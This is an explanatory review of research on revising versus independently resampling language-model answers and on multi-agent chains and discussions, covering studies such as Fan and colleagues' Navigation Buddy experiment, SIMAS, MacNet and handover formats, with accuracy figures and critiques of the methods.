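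Filtering was more dependable than rewriting. It raised Qwen3-32B's score on GPQA from 34.2 to 58.4 per cent, about the same as its score with no draft, while rewriting lowered it to 27.0. But filtering left GPT-OSS-20B at 45.8 per cent on the HMMT problems, 13 points below its score with no draft. Both methods at least double the cost, and the same money would pay for another independent attempt.

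They also trained GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples. Half showed the model rejecting a wrong draft and starting afresh, and half showed it accepting a right draft and reusing the answer. After training, the model scored 2 to 23 points higher on all four maths sets when given wrong drafts, but 22 to 28 points lower when given right ones. Together, these changes lower the model's break-even accuracy on three of the four sets, so repeated revision would settle at a lower score than before.

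### Why voting can succeed where revision fails

In a separate experiment, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, using each answer as the draft for the next round. Accuracy, averaged over 16 such sequences, fell gradually, while the accuracy of majority voting over independent answers from the same model rose steadily. Cheng and colleagues call the decline self-deterioration. GPT-OSS-20B was among the models that wrong drafts affected most, so it is not a typical case.

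The decline is explained by how often the model keeps right answers and fixes wrong ones. On the HMMT problems, it answered correctly 76.8 per cent of the time after seeing a right draft and 20.5 per cent after seeing a wrong one. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy when more than about 47 per cent of the drafts are right, and the model scored 58.6 per cent from scratch. On the other three maths sets, this break-even point is 9 to 12 points below the score from scratch. The drafts in these tests came from other models, so the rates may differ when the model revises its own.

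Voting works because independent mistakes can cancel out. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time with three attempts and 78.7 per cent with 15. The right answer can win with less than half the votes, because wrong answers to a maths problem are often scattered over many numbers. In a chain of revisions, a mistake in the first draft tends to reappear in the second and third, so the later drafts can't be relied on to outvote it.

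Voting doesn't help when a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, because adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared revision and independent sampling on competition maths and coding problems. They used models that reason at length before answering, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-14B. With the same number of answers, independent sampling did better. They then tested three possible reasons:

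- Voting or selection. Independent sampling ends by choosing among several answers, while a chain normally keeps the last one. Choosing among a chain's answers in the same way narrowed the gap on coding problems but did not close it.
- Longer prompts. A reviser has more to read. But adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did not lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on coding problems.
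- Less exploration. Answers in a chain resembled one another more than independent answers did, and models spent much less reasoning on later answers.

The evidence favours the last explanation. In one chain, Qwen3-14B answered 147 to a maths problem on both its seventh and eighth attempts, with almost the same working. The correct answer was 735. Gu and colleagues also traced which parts of the prompt the model drew on while writing, and found a pattern associated with copying, whether the earlier answers were right or wrong.

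Comparing equal numbers of answers favours independent sampling, because a model that reasons less in later rounds of revision also generates fewer tokens. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) compared up to 40 rounds of revision with ten independent answers from two reasoning models. Even for the same number of generated tokens, independent sampling produced a larger rise in coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer among the attempts. Coverage is useful only if something can then pick out the right answer.

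### Regenerating an answer instead of editing it

A system can also check an answer and start again only if the check fails. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) built such a system in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* and compared it with Self-Refine on nine sets of questions covering maths, logic, general reasoning, law and news. The table shows average accuracy by the number of Self-Refine rounds, and for a single pass with worked examples in the prompt.

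| Model | Single pass | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 61.2% | 52.2% | 50.4% | 51.6% | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 53.8% | 52.6% | 52.5% | 50.9% |

Most of the damage came within the first two rounds, and later rounds changed little. Both models are old and weak by current standards, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of what a current model would do.

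The regeneration system scored 69.9 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 68.1 per cent with Llama. Unlike Self-Refine, it had help from a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, which had studied the weaker model's mistakes on practice questions before the test and written corrections and short pieces of advice. For each new question, the system retrieved the most relevant of these notes. The weaker model used them to check its answer and, if the check failed, to solve the question again without seeing its previous answer.

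The notes seem to account for much of the gain. When the models had the notes from the start and answered only once, GPT-3.5 scored 66.0 per cent and Llama 68.2. Checking and regenerating therefore added nothing for Llama. GPT-3.5's extra gain came mainly from GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K.

A fairer test of regeneration keeps the notes and the check the same and changes only what happens after a failed check. Li and colleagues ran this test with GPT-3.5 on 500 GSM-Hard questions. Accuracy was 53.6 per cent when the model edited the rejected answer and 64.0 per cent when it started again. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but it comes from a single model and dataset.

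### The case for revision

The strongest results in favour of revision come from Sharma and Chopra's *The Sequential Edge* (2025). They gave five openly available models three, six or nine attempts at each question, either independently or in a chain. The questions came from GPQA and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American maths competition. Each attempt could use up to 4,096 tokens, so both methods had the same total token limit. The chain was more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B solved 76.7 per cent of the AIME 2025 problems with a chain of six attempts and 30.0 per cent with six independent ones.

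The limit of 4,096 tokens probably explains much of this, because a hard competition problem can require more reasoning than that. An independent attempt that reaches the limit may produce no usable answer, and the next one has to start over. In the chain, the model received all its earlier reasoning and a prompt that began "Wait, continue your analysis", so it could continue from where it had stopped. Such a chain is closer to one long attempt than to repeated revision of a finished answer.

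The results fit this explanation, since the chain's average lead was about 19 points on the two AIME sets but only 4.5 on GPQA, where answers are multiple choice and may need less working. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, also found that lengthening a single line of reasoning used tokens more efficiently than voting over attempts of a fixed length. However, voting could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster, because the attempts can run at the same time.

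Some evidence goes against this explanation. When Sharma and Chopra raised the total allowance from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens for Qwen3-30B on GPQA, the chain stayed 6.6 to 8.9 points ahead. They did not report how many attempts hit the limit in the main experiment, which would help settle the question.

The size of the advantage is uncertain for two other reasons. The budget counts only the tokens the model may write, but in a chain of six full-length attempts the model also reads about 61,000 tokens of its own earlier reasoning, which independent attempts don't require. Some of the published scores also disagree. For GPT-OSS-20B with a chain of six attempts on AIME 2025, one table gives 60.0 per cent, while another gives no more than 50.0 under any of seven voting methods. Independent sampling scored 46.7, so the lead could be 13 points or only 3.

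Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) had earlier recommended mixing the two approaches in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise wrong answers to maths problems, because prompting alone did not work. The trained model still turned about 38 per cent of its right answers into wrong ones, so they used a vote or a separately trained verifier to choose among all the answers in a chain. With this selection step, revision did slightly better than independent sampling.

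Snell and colleagues found that revision alone worked best on easy questions, while hard ones needed a mixture of separate attempts and revisions. This makes sense if a first answer to an easy question is usually almost right, while a hard question may need a different approach. Choosing the mixture according to difficulty matched the accuracy of independent sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation. But that figure leaves out the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 sample answers per question.

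The four main comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Room for each attempt | What the next attempt sees | Final answer from the chain | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | About 32,000 tokens | Previous answer without its reasoning | Last one | Independent sampling |
| Gu and colleagues | About 32,000 tokens, or no set limit | One or all earlier answers, with reasoning removed or summarised | Last one, or chosen from all | Independent sampling |
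| Sharma and Chopra | 4,096 tokens | All earlier attempts with their reasoning | Vote across the chain | Revision |
| Snell and colleagues | Not comparable, as the model is older | Up to four earlier answers | Chosen from all | Revision, narrowly |

How the final answer is chosen cannot fully explain the disagreement, because chains still did worse when Gu and colleagues used voting and selection with them. More likely causes are how much space the model has to work in and whether it can see its earlier reasoning. A model that runs out of space leaves useful unfinished work for the next attempt, but one that finishes passes on a complete argument, which the next attempt is likely to follow even if it is wrong.

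Reliable feedback also helps revision. When Gu and colleagues showed models the errors from every test of their code, including tests that are normally hidden, chains caught up with independent sampling for two of three models. *ReAPO* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on AIME problems, letting it try again after seeing a verifier's verdict on its first attempt. Independent sampling was slightly better when the model had only a few attempts. With a very large budget, retrying with the verdict reached the same coverage as 2,048 independent attempts while generating about 40% fewer answers.

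## Five agents in a chain writing one program

A program made of many files is harder to judge than the answer to a maths problem, because a later agent can improve one part and lose another. Fan and colleagues had a chain of three agents write a navigation app, then added two more programming agents without raising the total number of tokens. The quality score fell from 0.50 to 0.17, below the 0.27 that a single agent scored.

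Fan and colleagues published this experiment in February 2026, in the appendix of a paper that argues for better ways to compare teams of agents with single agents. The experiment covers only one app, and they present it as an illustration. But they show some of the agents' code, so readers can see what went wrong.

### How the collaboration gain works

Fan and colleagues write the collaboration gain as Γ (gamma):

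Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is the team's score, and Φ_S is the score of its equal-budget baseline. A gain above 1 means the team achieved something that extra computation alone would not have. At 1 or below, the extra agents were not worth adding.

The best use of the single agent's budget depends on the task. For a set of maths problems, Fan and colleagues would have the agent make many independent attempts and credit it with every problem it solves at least once. For a single product, such as a program, they would have it reason for longer or review its own work. They also require the single agent to use the strongest model in the team, so that a better model can't explain any advantage the team shows.

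The quality score is the one from the ChatDev study, and *ChatDev 2.0* (2026) still uses it:

Quality = completeness × executability × consistency

Completeness measures whether the code has leftover placeholders, and executability measures whether it runs. Consistency measures how similar the code is in meaning to the request. A model converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and more similar embeddings give a higher score. The overall score multiplies the three measures, so a program that does not run scores zero however complete it is.

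*UA-ChatDev* (2026) describes completeness as a yes-or-no measure for each program, but it gives the navigation app scores such as 0.35 and 0.42. Fan and colleagues do not explain whether they scored programs as partly complete or averaged several runs. Their scores are therefore best compared with one another, not with ChatDev's.

### From one agent to five

The app, Navigation Buddy, was meant to give directions in real time. The request came from a collection of 1,200 that Qian and colleagues built for ChatDev. All the agents ran on Qwen3 models with about 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. Each system had a limit of 20,000 tokens, which the agents in a chain had to share. The single agent could use all of them and was told to reason step by step.

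| System | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality | Collaboration gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.35 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| Chief executive, technology officer, programmer | 0.42 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 1.26 |
| Same three roles, specialist coding model as programmer | 0.60 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| Same roles plus two more programmers | 0.23 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.63 |

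The first chain has a quality of 0.42 × 1 × 0.81 = 0.34 and a gain of 0.34 / 0.27 = 1.26. The chief executive agent described what the app should do and asked for code without shortcuts. The technology officer turned this into a plan of 15 files, with separate folders for the core functions, the map and GPS connections, the services and the utilities. The programmer then wrote the code, including a check that rejects an invalid starting point.

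The single agent took more shortcuts. Its function for finding the user's location always returned the text "XYZ", and its navigation function printed a route once instead of updating it as the user moved. Fan and colleagues think the agent lost track of its plan as the text grew longer.

Even so, this program scored 1 for executability, like all the others. *Co-Saving* (2025) points out that this measure is weak because code that leaves out much of the requested work can still compile and run. In this experiment, executability could not distinguish a working navigation app from an imitation, so the differences in quality come from the other two measures, mostly completeness.

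Fan and colleagues next switched the programmer to Qwen3-Coder, a model specialised for writing code. The new programmer added a background process that checks for updates every 30 seconds, which the technology officer had not specified. Quality rose to 0.50 and the gain to 1.85.

The figure of 1.85 is probably too high because the single agent still used the general-purpose model. By Fan and colleagues' own rule, it should have switched to the specialist model too. If the switch had raised the single agent's score in the same proportion as the team's, from 0.27 to about 0.40, the gain would have stayed at 1.26. The specialist model might have helped a single agent more or less than that, so the single agent would have to be retested with that model to find the actual gain.

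In the last test, Fan and colleagues extended the chain to five agents by adding Programmer 2 and Programmer 3. Each had instructions to improve the previous programmer's code step by step, by fixing bugs and making the logic more robust. Completeness fell to 0.23. Consistency also fell, but that explains little of the drop in quality, because quality would have been only 0.19 even if consistency had stayed at 0.83.

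The paper does not state which model the two new programmers used. If they used the general-purpose model, part of the decline could come from handing a specialist's code to weaker programmers. The five-agent chain still scored half as high as the first chain, in which every agent used the general-purpose model.

### What Programmer 2 did

Programmer 2 replaced the multi-file project with a single script. The script set the user's location to latitude 0 and longitude 0, and its route was a fixed list of directions, beginning with "Head east for 2.5 km". It asked the user to type in a latitude, but the route was the same whatever the user entered.

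The script ran without errors, so a check that only started the program would have missed the problem. A few simple tests could have caught it, for example by confirming that the planned files still existed or that two different starting points produced different routes.

Programmer 3 then worked from this script. Fan and colleagues scored only the end result, so it is unclear how good the project was when Programmer 1 finished it, or whether Programmer 3 repaired some of the damage or added to it. The score of 0.50 comes from a separate run with three agents, so it is only a rough guide to the quality of Programmer 1's version. With a score after each stage, as in the ChatDev study, a developer could have kept the best version.

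### Two measures of what passed along the chain

Fan and colleagues used two further measures to find where the chain went wrong. Content entropy describes how widely the agents' output is spread over different types of content. If p_i is the probability that the output belongs to type i, the entropy is:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 0 when all the output is of one type and 2 when four types are equally likely. Falling entropy can mean that the agents are settling on a solution or that one of them has ignored something important.

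Evolutionary distance describes how much the meaning of the work changes between steps. It uses embeddings, as the consistency score does. For each agent, v_t is the embedding of its current state and v_(t−1) the embedding of its previous one:

D = Σ (1 − cos(v_t, v_(t−1)))

The sum runs over all the agents. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so an agent whose state has not changed adds nothing to the distance. An agent whose new state is unrelated to its old one adds about 1.

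Early in the chain, entropy fell gently while distance rose, with the largest rise between the technology officer and Programmer 1. Fan and colleagues consider this healthy because the agents were turning a plan into code. Both measures dropped sharply at Programmer 2 and rose again at Programmer 3. They conclude that Programmer 2 couldn't process all of Programmer 1's project, so it dropped the structure and kept only part of the content. Programmer 3 then added new material to the damaged program.

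The drop in entropy fits this account, but the drop in distance is harder to reconcile with it. Fan and colleagues write elsewhere that a very small distance usually means agents are repeating themselves, while a very large one suggests they have lost earlier context. Programmer 2 had discarded most of a project's structure, so by that guide the distance should have risen.

This may be because embeddings capture a text's topic better than its organisation, and a 15-file navigation system has the same topic as a short navigation script. The consistency scores have the same limitation. The five-agent chain's program scored 0.74, close to the single agent's 0.76 and not far below the best chain's 0.83. Both measures show that something changed at Programmer 2, as does the code, but neither measure shows the cause.

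### Too much to read, or too little room to write?

Programmer 2 cannot literally have run out of context. Qwen, the developer, gives the general-purpose model a context length of 262,144 tokens, about 13 times the budget of the whole chain. Fan and colleagues refer to an "effective processing window", the amount of text the model can use well, which may be much smaller. That is plausible for a model of this size, but they did not test it, for instance by giving Programmer 2 projects of different lengths.

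The token budget is another possible explanation, though this is an inference, since Fan and colleagues do not report how they divided the 20,000 tokens or how many each agent used. An even split would give each agent about 6,700 tokens in a chain of three and 4,000 in a chain of five. The three programmers in the longer chain would together have 12,000 tokens, more than the single programmer in the shorter one. But if each had to hand on a complete program, that program would have to fit into 4,000 tokens. Spread over 15 files, this is about 270 tokens per file, or perhaps 25 to 30 lines of code. Writing a single short script would be an easy way to stay within the limit.

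Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared team layouts. They concluded that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little capacity left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four agents. Their trials were smaller, though, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens in total.

The budget explanation doesn't easily account for what the other programmers wrote. With an even split, Programmer 1 also had only 4,000 tokens but still produced a project of many files. A shared pool mostly used up by the earlier agents would have left Programmer 3 with even less than Programmer 2, yet Programmer 3 wrote new material. The explanation works better if the limit counts tokens read as well as written, because Programmer 1 had to read only a plan, while Programmer 2 had to read the plan's full implementation before writing anything.

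A record of each agent's token use would help decide between these possibilities. In their study of customer-service agents, Yang and Shi warned a system when its tokens were running low and labelled every run that ended because the budget ran out. A useful test for Navigation Buddy would give the five-agent chain about 33,000 tokens, so that each agent has as many as in the chain of three, and raise the single agent's limit by the same amount. If Programmer 2 still reduced the project to one script, a shortage of tokens would be an unlikely cause.

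### Rewriting instead of repairing

Programmer 2 may also have replaced the project because language models often rewrite code when asked to repair it, which researchers call over-editing. *PAFT* (2026) describes a program that needed only one word changed, a word that controls a loop. The model rewrote the nearby logic, moved another command and altered a comment.

Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, compared how much code people and models change when they fix a program. They paired 567 faulty programs, submitted by seven people to the programming contest site Codeforces, with the same people's later correct versions. They then asked three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.1, to fix the faulty programs while changing as few lines as possible. The models tended to change more lines than the people had, and sometimes wrote an entirely new solution.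 Larger models preserved more of the original code than smaller ones.

The models also solved more of the problems when they started from scratch than when they patched the faulty program, even when the human fix was small. This agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-3.5 did better at solving maths questions again than at editing rejected answers. But a contest program is short, so starting again takes little work. Rewriting a project of 15 files means reproducing everything that already worked, which puts much more working code at risk.

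Telling a model to look for bugs creates another risk when the code has none. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models repeatedly search for and fix bugs in 800 short contest programs, without test results or any record of earlier changes. The models regularly reported bugs in correct programs.

In runs that began with correct programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke 29 per cent of the correct programs and fixed 6 per cent of the faulty ones in each round when it made one edit at a time. At those rates, it would break as many programs as it fixed when about 17 per cent were correct. It broke 16.5 per cent when it rewrote the whole file instead, and 1.5 per cent when it did so with some randomness added to its choice of words.

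Rewriting was therefore safer than editing in that experiment. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model keeps a program's logic more consistent when it writes it all at once. But their programs were typically about 40 lines long and had no structure of folders and files to lose, so the result may not apply to Programmer 2's method.

Training can reduce over-editing. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for repairs that reuse the correct parts of a program. This raised scores by up to 31.4 per cent on a measure that combines a repair's correctness with its size. A simpler precaution for Navigation Buddy would have been to let Programmer 2 change only named sections of the existing files, so that it could not replace the whole project. The findings of Wang-Lin and colleagues are a reason to test the program after each such edit.

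### Five-agent chains on 90 other tasks

Navigation Buddy shows that extra programmers don't always improve a program, but one app can't show how often they make it worse. Models produce different code on each run, so another run might have kept the files. Under Fan and colleagues' own method, a factor counts as helpful only if the gain is statistically significant and lasting, and neither the rise to 1.85 nor the fall to 0.63 has been tested that way.

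A second experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. Fan and colleagues took 30 random tasks from each of three collections: the ChatDev software requests, IdeaBench (proposing research ideas) and CommonGen (writing sentences from given words). Five agents, all running on the same general-purpose Qwen3 model, worked either in a chain or in a tree that split into branches after the third agent. The baseline was a single agent with the same token budget. The chains did modestly better than the baseline, with a collaboration gain above 1, while the trees scored below 1.

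A chain of five agents is not bound to fail, even compared with a single agent that has the same resources. But the gains are uncertain because 30 tasks per collection is a small sample. If half of 30 programs are complete, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. Comparing both systems on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty, but a modest gain could still be partly due to chance.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the trees did worse because the overhead of coordinating the branches outweighed the benefit of working in parallel. Branches also produce two versions of the work, so the outcome may depend on how the system merges or chooses between them. Kim and colleagues found losses on software too, using real bug reports from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. With equal budgets, their four team layouts scored 2 to 15 per cent below the single agent. The layout in which the agents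 never communicated did worst, although each model attempted only 20 of the reports.

The two experiments by Fan and colleagues differ in more than the number of tasks. The Navigation Buddy chain had three programmers, two of them told to improve existing code, and a fixed limit of 20,000 tokens. In the larger experiment, Fan and colleagues matched the single agent's token budget to the team's but don't report its size, so those chains may have had more tokens to work with. The difference in results may therefore come from the extra agents' tasks and their token budgets. Rerunning the larger experiment with repeated programmers, first under a tight limit and then under a generous one, would separate the two effects.

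## Adding agents one at a time to a discussion

The five-agent programming chain's results may have depended as much on the extra agents' instructions and the shared token limit as on the number of agents. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of adding agents. Their Sequential Iterative Multi-Agent System (SIMAS) puts one to eight agents, all running on the same model, into one discussion with a shared transcript. They concluded that accuracy rises as the first few agents join and falls as more do.

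### The procedure and its cost

Before a discussion starts, the model writes a profile for each agent, with a personality, an area of expertise and a few beliefs. The discussion then runs as follows:

1. The history contains only the question.
2. The first agent reads the history and adds a reply. The second agent reads the question and that reply, adds its own, and so on to the last agent.
3. The agents speak again in the same order until they have completed three rounds.
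4. The first agent reads the whole history and writes the final answer.

The agents do not vote, and none of them has the job of checking the others.

Suppose the question is q tokens long and each reply is r tokens long. With n agents, there are 3n replies and one more call for the final answer. The first call reads only the question, the second reads the question and one reply, the third reads the question and two replies, and so on. Over the whole discussion, the agents read:

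(3n + 1)·q + r·3n(3n + 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of n, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the reading. At 200 tokens per reply, one agent rereads a total of 1,200 tokens of discussion, four agents reread 15,600, and eight reread 60,000.

Li and colleagues did not give the single agent a matching budget, so extra computation may explain a team's gains but not its losses.

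### Results for one to eight agents

Li and colleagues took 17 questions from each of six MMLU subjects and ran every set-up three times. They also used a set of analogy questions. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

Both small models became less accurate when a second agent joined, and their accuracy fell further as more were added. The clearest rise and fall in accuracy came from the larger Qwen model, in a version of the test that kept text length constant. On abstract algebra, it scored 60.78 per cent with two agents, 72.55 per cent with four and 64.71 per cent with eight. On college physics, it scored 72.55 per cent with three to six agents and less with eight.

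The larger Llama model fits the pattern poorly. On four of the six subjects it did worse with eight agents than with one:

| Subject | One agent | An intermediate size | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 58.8% | – | 25.5% |
| Abstract algebra | 52.9% | 45.1% (three agents) | 25.5% |
| College computer science | 56.9% | 45.1% (six agents) | 27.5% |
| Philosophy | 94.1% | 60.8% (four agents) | 74.5% |

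The results in philosophy even partly recover. To find out why, Li and colleagues read the discussions of one question about Aristotle. With four or five agents, apologies and praise took up much of the discussion, and some agents introduced a rival interpretation. With eight, so many agents repeated the usual answer that it outweighed the rival one.

Li and colleagues claim an inverted U only for systems that are "sufficiently driven", meaning that at least two team sizes match or beat a single agent. This condition excludes cases where accuracy falls from the start. Because the cases were chosen partly for their rise in accuracy, a developer can't use the rule to predict whether adding a second agent will help.

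### How much could be chance?

Each score is based on 51 answers, from 17 questions and three repeats. Qwen's three abstract algebra scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 right answers, so the drop from four agents to eight is four answers.

Random variation could produce a curve like this. If the true accuracy were 67 per cent at every team size, the best of eight scores would typically be about 9 points above the average. The best score would come from a team size between the smallest and the largest three times in four, which would look like an inverted U. This calculation is rough because answers to the same repeated question are not independent, but it shows that the Qwen results can establish little.

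Llama's losses are much harder to attribute to chance. On formal logic, its correct answers fell from 30 with one agent to 13 with eight. The evidence that a long discussion can hurt is therefore stronger than the evidence that a short one helps.

When Li and colleagues removed beliefs from the agents' profiles, accuracy on philosophy rose by about 22 points for Llama and 24 for Qwen, so the content of the profiles could matter as much as the number of agents. All four models date from 2024, and current models may handle discussions with many agents better.

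### Is the transcript simply too long?

To separate the effect of more agents from that of a longer transcript, Li and colleagues padded the history with neutral filler so that its total length was the same for every team size. Qwen's accuracy still rose and then fell as agents were added. The abstract algebra figures come from this experiment. They attributed the decline to "coordination overhead", meaning redundant information and conflicting lines of reasoning.

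The padding test is good evidence that length is not the only cause. But a plausible, mistaken argument from another agent is harder to ignore than neutral filler. Gu and colleagues found a similar contrast in revision, where earlier answers led models to copy but irrelevant code did no harm. Coordination overhead also covers several things, and the padding test does not show which of them causes the decline. Li and colleagues ran the test only on Qwen, whose decline was small enough to be due to chance.

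They then ran discussions with the larger Llama model in AutoGen, a framework that chooses who speaks next instead of following a fixed order. Accuracy on abstract algebra peaked at 75 per cent with four and five agents, then dropped to 50 per cent with six. On philosophy it fell steadily, from 94.1 per cent with two agents to 86.7 per cent with eight. Because accuracy also declined in this second system, the fixed speaking order is less likely to be the cause. However, 17 questions or 51 answers cannot produce a score of exactly 50 per cent, so these runs must have counted a different number of answers, and Li and colleagues do not explain why.

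### One agent reasoning alone

Li and colleagues also compared SIMAS with a single agent that reasoned step by step and answered in one pass. The single agent did far better on the AIME 2025 maths problems. On open-ended questions and programming projects, each method did better with one of the two large models.

One of their transcripts shows how agents can lose track of a maths problem during a discussion. Three agents had to find which of the numbers 0 to 4 make x⁵ + 3x³ + x² + 2x divisible by 5. The answer is 0 and 4.

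In the first round, the agents correctly found that 0 works and 1 does not. In the second, one agent tested 2 using a different formula, x³ + 2x + 1, and none of the agents noticed. In the third, another agent repeated the wrong formula and stated that 0 was the only solution, although no agent had tested 3 or 4. The remaining messages were mostly thanks, but in one the agent that had tested 1 and 2 apologized for not contributing.

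Each agent did a small part of the work and trusted the rest. A single agent can make the same mistakes, but it has no reason to assume that another agent is testing the remaining numbers.

More structured discussions sometimes do better than one agent. Li and colleagues cite another study in which AutoGen and a debate system each scored 20.0 per cent on AIME 2024 with the larger Llama model, while one agent scored 16.7 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 30.

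### MacNet

A system called MacNet seemed to show the opposite of what SIMAS showed. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) reported that quality rose as they added agents, then levelled off. Their largest network had more than a thousand agents.

MacNet places actor agents at the points of a network and critic agents on the one-way links between them. Each critic reads the artefact that one actor produced and tells the next actor how to improve it. The next actor passes on only the improved artefact, not the conversation that led to it.

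In a chain, each actor receives a single artefact however many agents came before it, so total reading grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. In a mesh, where every actor is linked to all the later ones, the last actor receives an artefact from each of the others. The amount it reads grows in proportion to the number of actors, but would grow with the square of that number if it also received the conversations.

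The headline agent count includes critics as well as actors. With one critic per link, a mesh of 64 actors has 2,016 links and 2,080 agents, while a chain of 64 actors has 63 links and 127 agents.

Qian and colleagues first compared layouts with about four actors, all running on GPT-3.5. The actors answered MMLU questions, wrote short programs for the HumanEval benchmark, developed software from ChatDev's requests, and wrote sentences from given words.

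| Layout | MMLU | Short programs | Software requests | Sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 35.4 | 61.0 | 72.2 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| Chain | 66.3 | 37.2 | 80.6 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| Star | 44.6 | 55.5 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 62.7 |
| Tree | 34.2 | 48.8 | 80.4 | 77.2 | 60.2 |
| Mesh | 68.3 | 51.2 | 77.9 | 55.3 | 63.2 |
| Random links | 68.8 | 52.4 | 80.5 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

The chain scored highest on software requests and lowest on short programs, where it was 24 points below a single agent. In a separate test on software, actors carried out 93 per cent of the critics' suggestions, so a mistaken suggestion was likely to end up in the code. The chain's gain on MMLU should be treated cautiously because the single agent scored only about 10 points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. A better prompt for the single agent might have closed much of the gap.

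When agents passed on only the artefact, those in deep networks sometimes reverted to an earlier version, which Qian and colleagues attribute to losing track of distant agents. An artefact contains the last agent's decisions but not always the reasons for them, so a later agent may have no record that an earlier one tried and rejected an idea.

### Does MacNet's growth hold up?

Qian and colleagues increased the number of actors from one to 64. Quality rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, which they describe with a logistic curve:

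quality = γ / (1 + e^(−β(log n − α))) + δ

Here n is the number of actors, and the four Greek letters are constants fitted separately for each layout. If the number of actors doubled each time, there were only seven sizes to fit, and a curve with four adjustable constants can match many shapes with so few points. Most layouts levelled off at around a hundred agents, and Qian and colleagues suggest about 16 actors as a reasonable choice.

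Longer output may explain part of the rise. Artefacts were about 7.5 times longer with 16 actors than with one, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures favour length. Extra length can mean a more complete program, but it can also raise a score without making the program more useful.

They partly controlled for compute by giving the rival methods as many model calls as MacNet. Majority voting then added only 0.9 per cent and stopped improving at about eight agents. This comparison is fairer than the one in SIMAS, but methods that make the same number of calls can still use different numbers of tokens.

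### Testing what to hand over

MacNet passes on artefacts and SIMAS passes on transcripts, but this may not explain why MacNet improved and SIMAS declined, because the systems also differ in their models, tasks and scoring, and SIMAS has no critics. In *What Should Agents Say?*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested the handover more directly. They kept a chain of four agents (planner, critic, refiner and solver) and changed only what each one passed on.

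The table shows average accuracy and tokens per problem across two sets of AIME problems, GPQA and a set of school-level science questions. The last column shows results for their own format, a short record of what the agent did, the evidence for it and the result.

| Model | Whole transcript | Previous message only | Short record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.1% (26,900) | 67.2% (28,200) | 69.5% (24,200) |
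| Qwen3-14B | 66.2% (24,800) | 68.7% (21,900) | 71.2% (19,800) |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0% (32,800) | 71.8% (21,900) | 73.7% (19,100) |

All three models scored lowest when given the whole transcript. Most of the difference came from the AIME problems. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B scored 60.4 per cent with the whole transcript and 71.2 per cent with only the previous message, while on GPQA it scored 65.7 per cent both ways.

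In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues passed on only the plan or critique. With the larger models, this worked about as well as the other short handovers, but it worked less well with Qwen3-8B. They suggest that a weaker model may leave something necessary out of the plan or critique.

A short handover also fails when the next agent needs evidence it cannot get elsewhere. Huang and colleagues gave two agents different halves of the documents needed to answer a question. The agents did much worse when one passed on only its conclusion, because the other had not seen the evidence behind it.

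Repeated summarising can also lose information. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tracked how well rules that agents had worked out for themselves survived a chain of handovers. Most of the loss came when an agent summarised an earlier summary instead of the original evidence. A long chain should therefore keep the original material available, even if each agent normally reads only a short record.

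### Why identical agents add so little

A better handover does not stop agents on the same model from sharing blind spots.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard formula from survey statistics to measure this. If N agents have an average correlation of ρ (rho) between their answers, they are worth this many independent agents:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)·ρ)

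When ρ is 0, each agent counts as one independent agent. When ρ is 0.5, two agents are worth 1.33 independent ones and eight are worth 1.78, and the total stays below 2 no matter how many more join.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the answers of 30 agents that debated were about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on hard maths problems. When 30 agents each revised their own answers alone on the maths problems, the answers were about as varied as those of six independent agents. Accuracy rose from about 10 per cent by 18.2 points with revising alone and by 16.4 points with debate. Most of the benefit therefore came from agents reconsidering their own answers rather than reading those of others.

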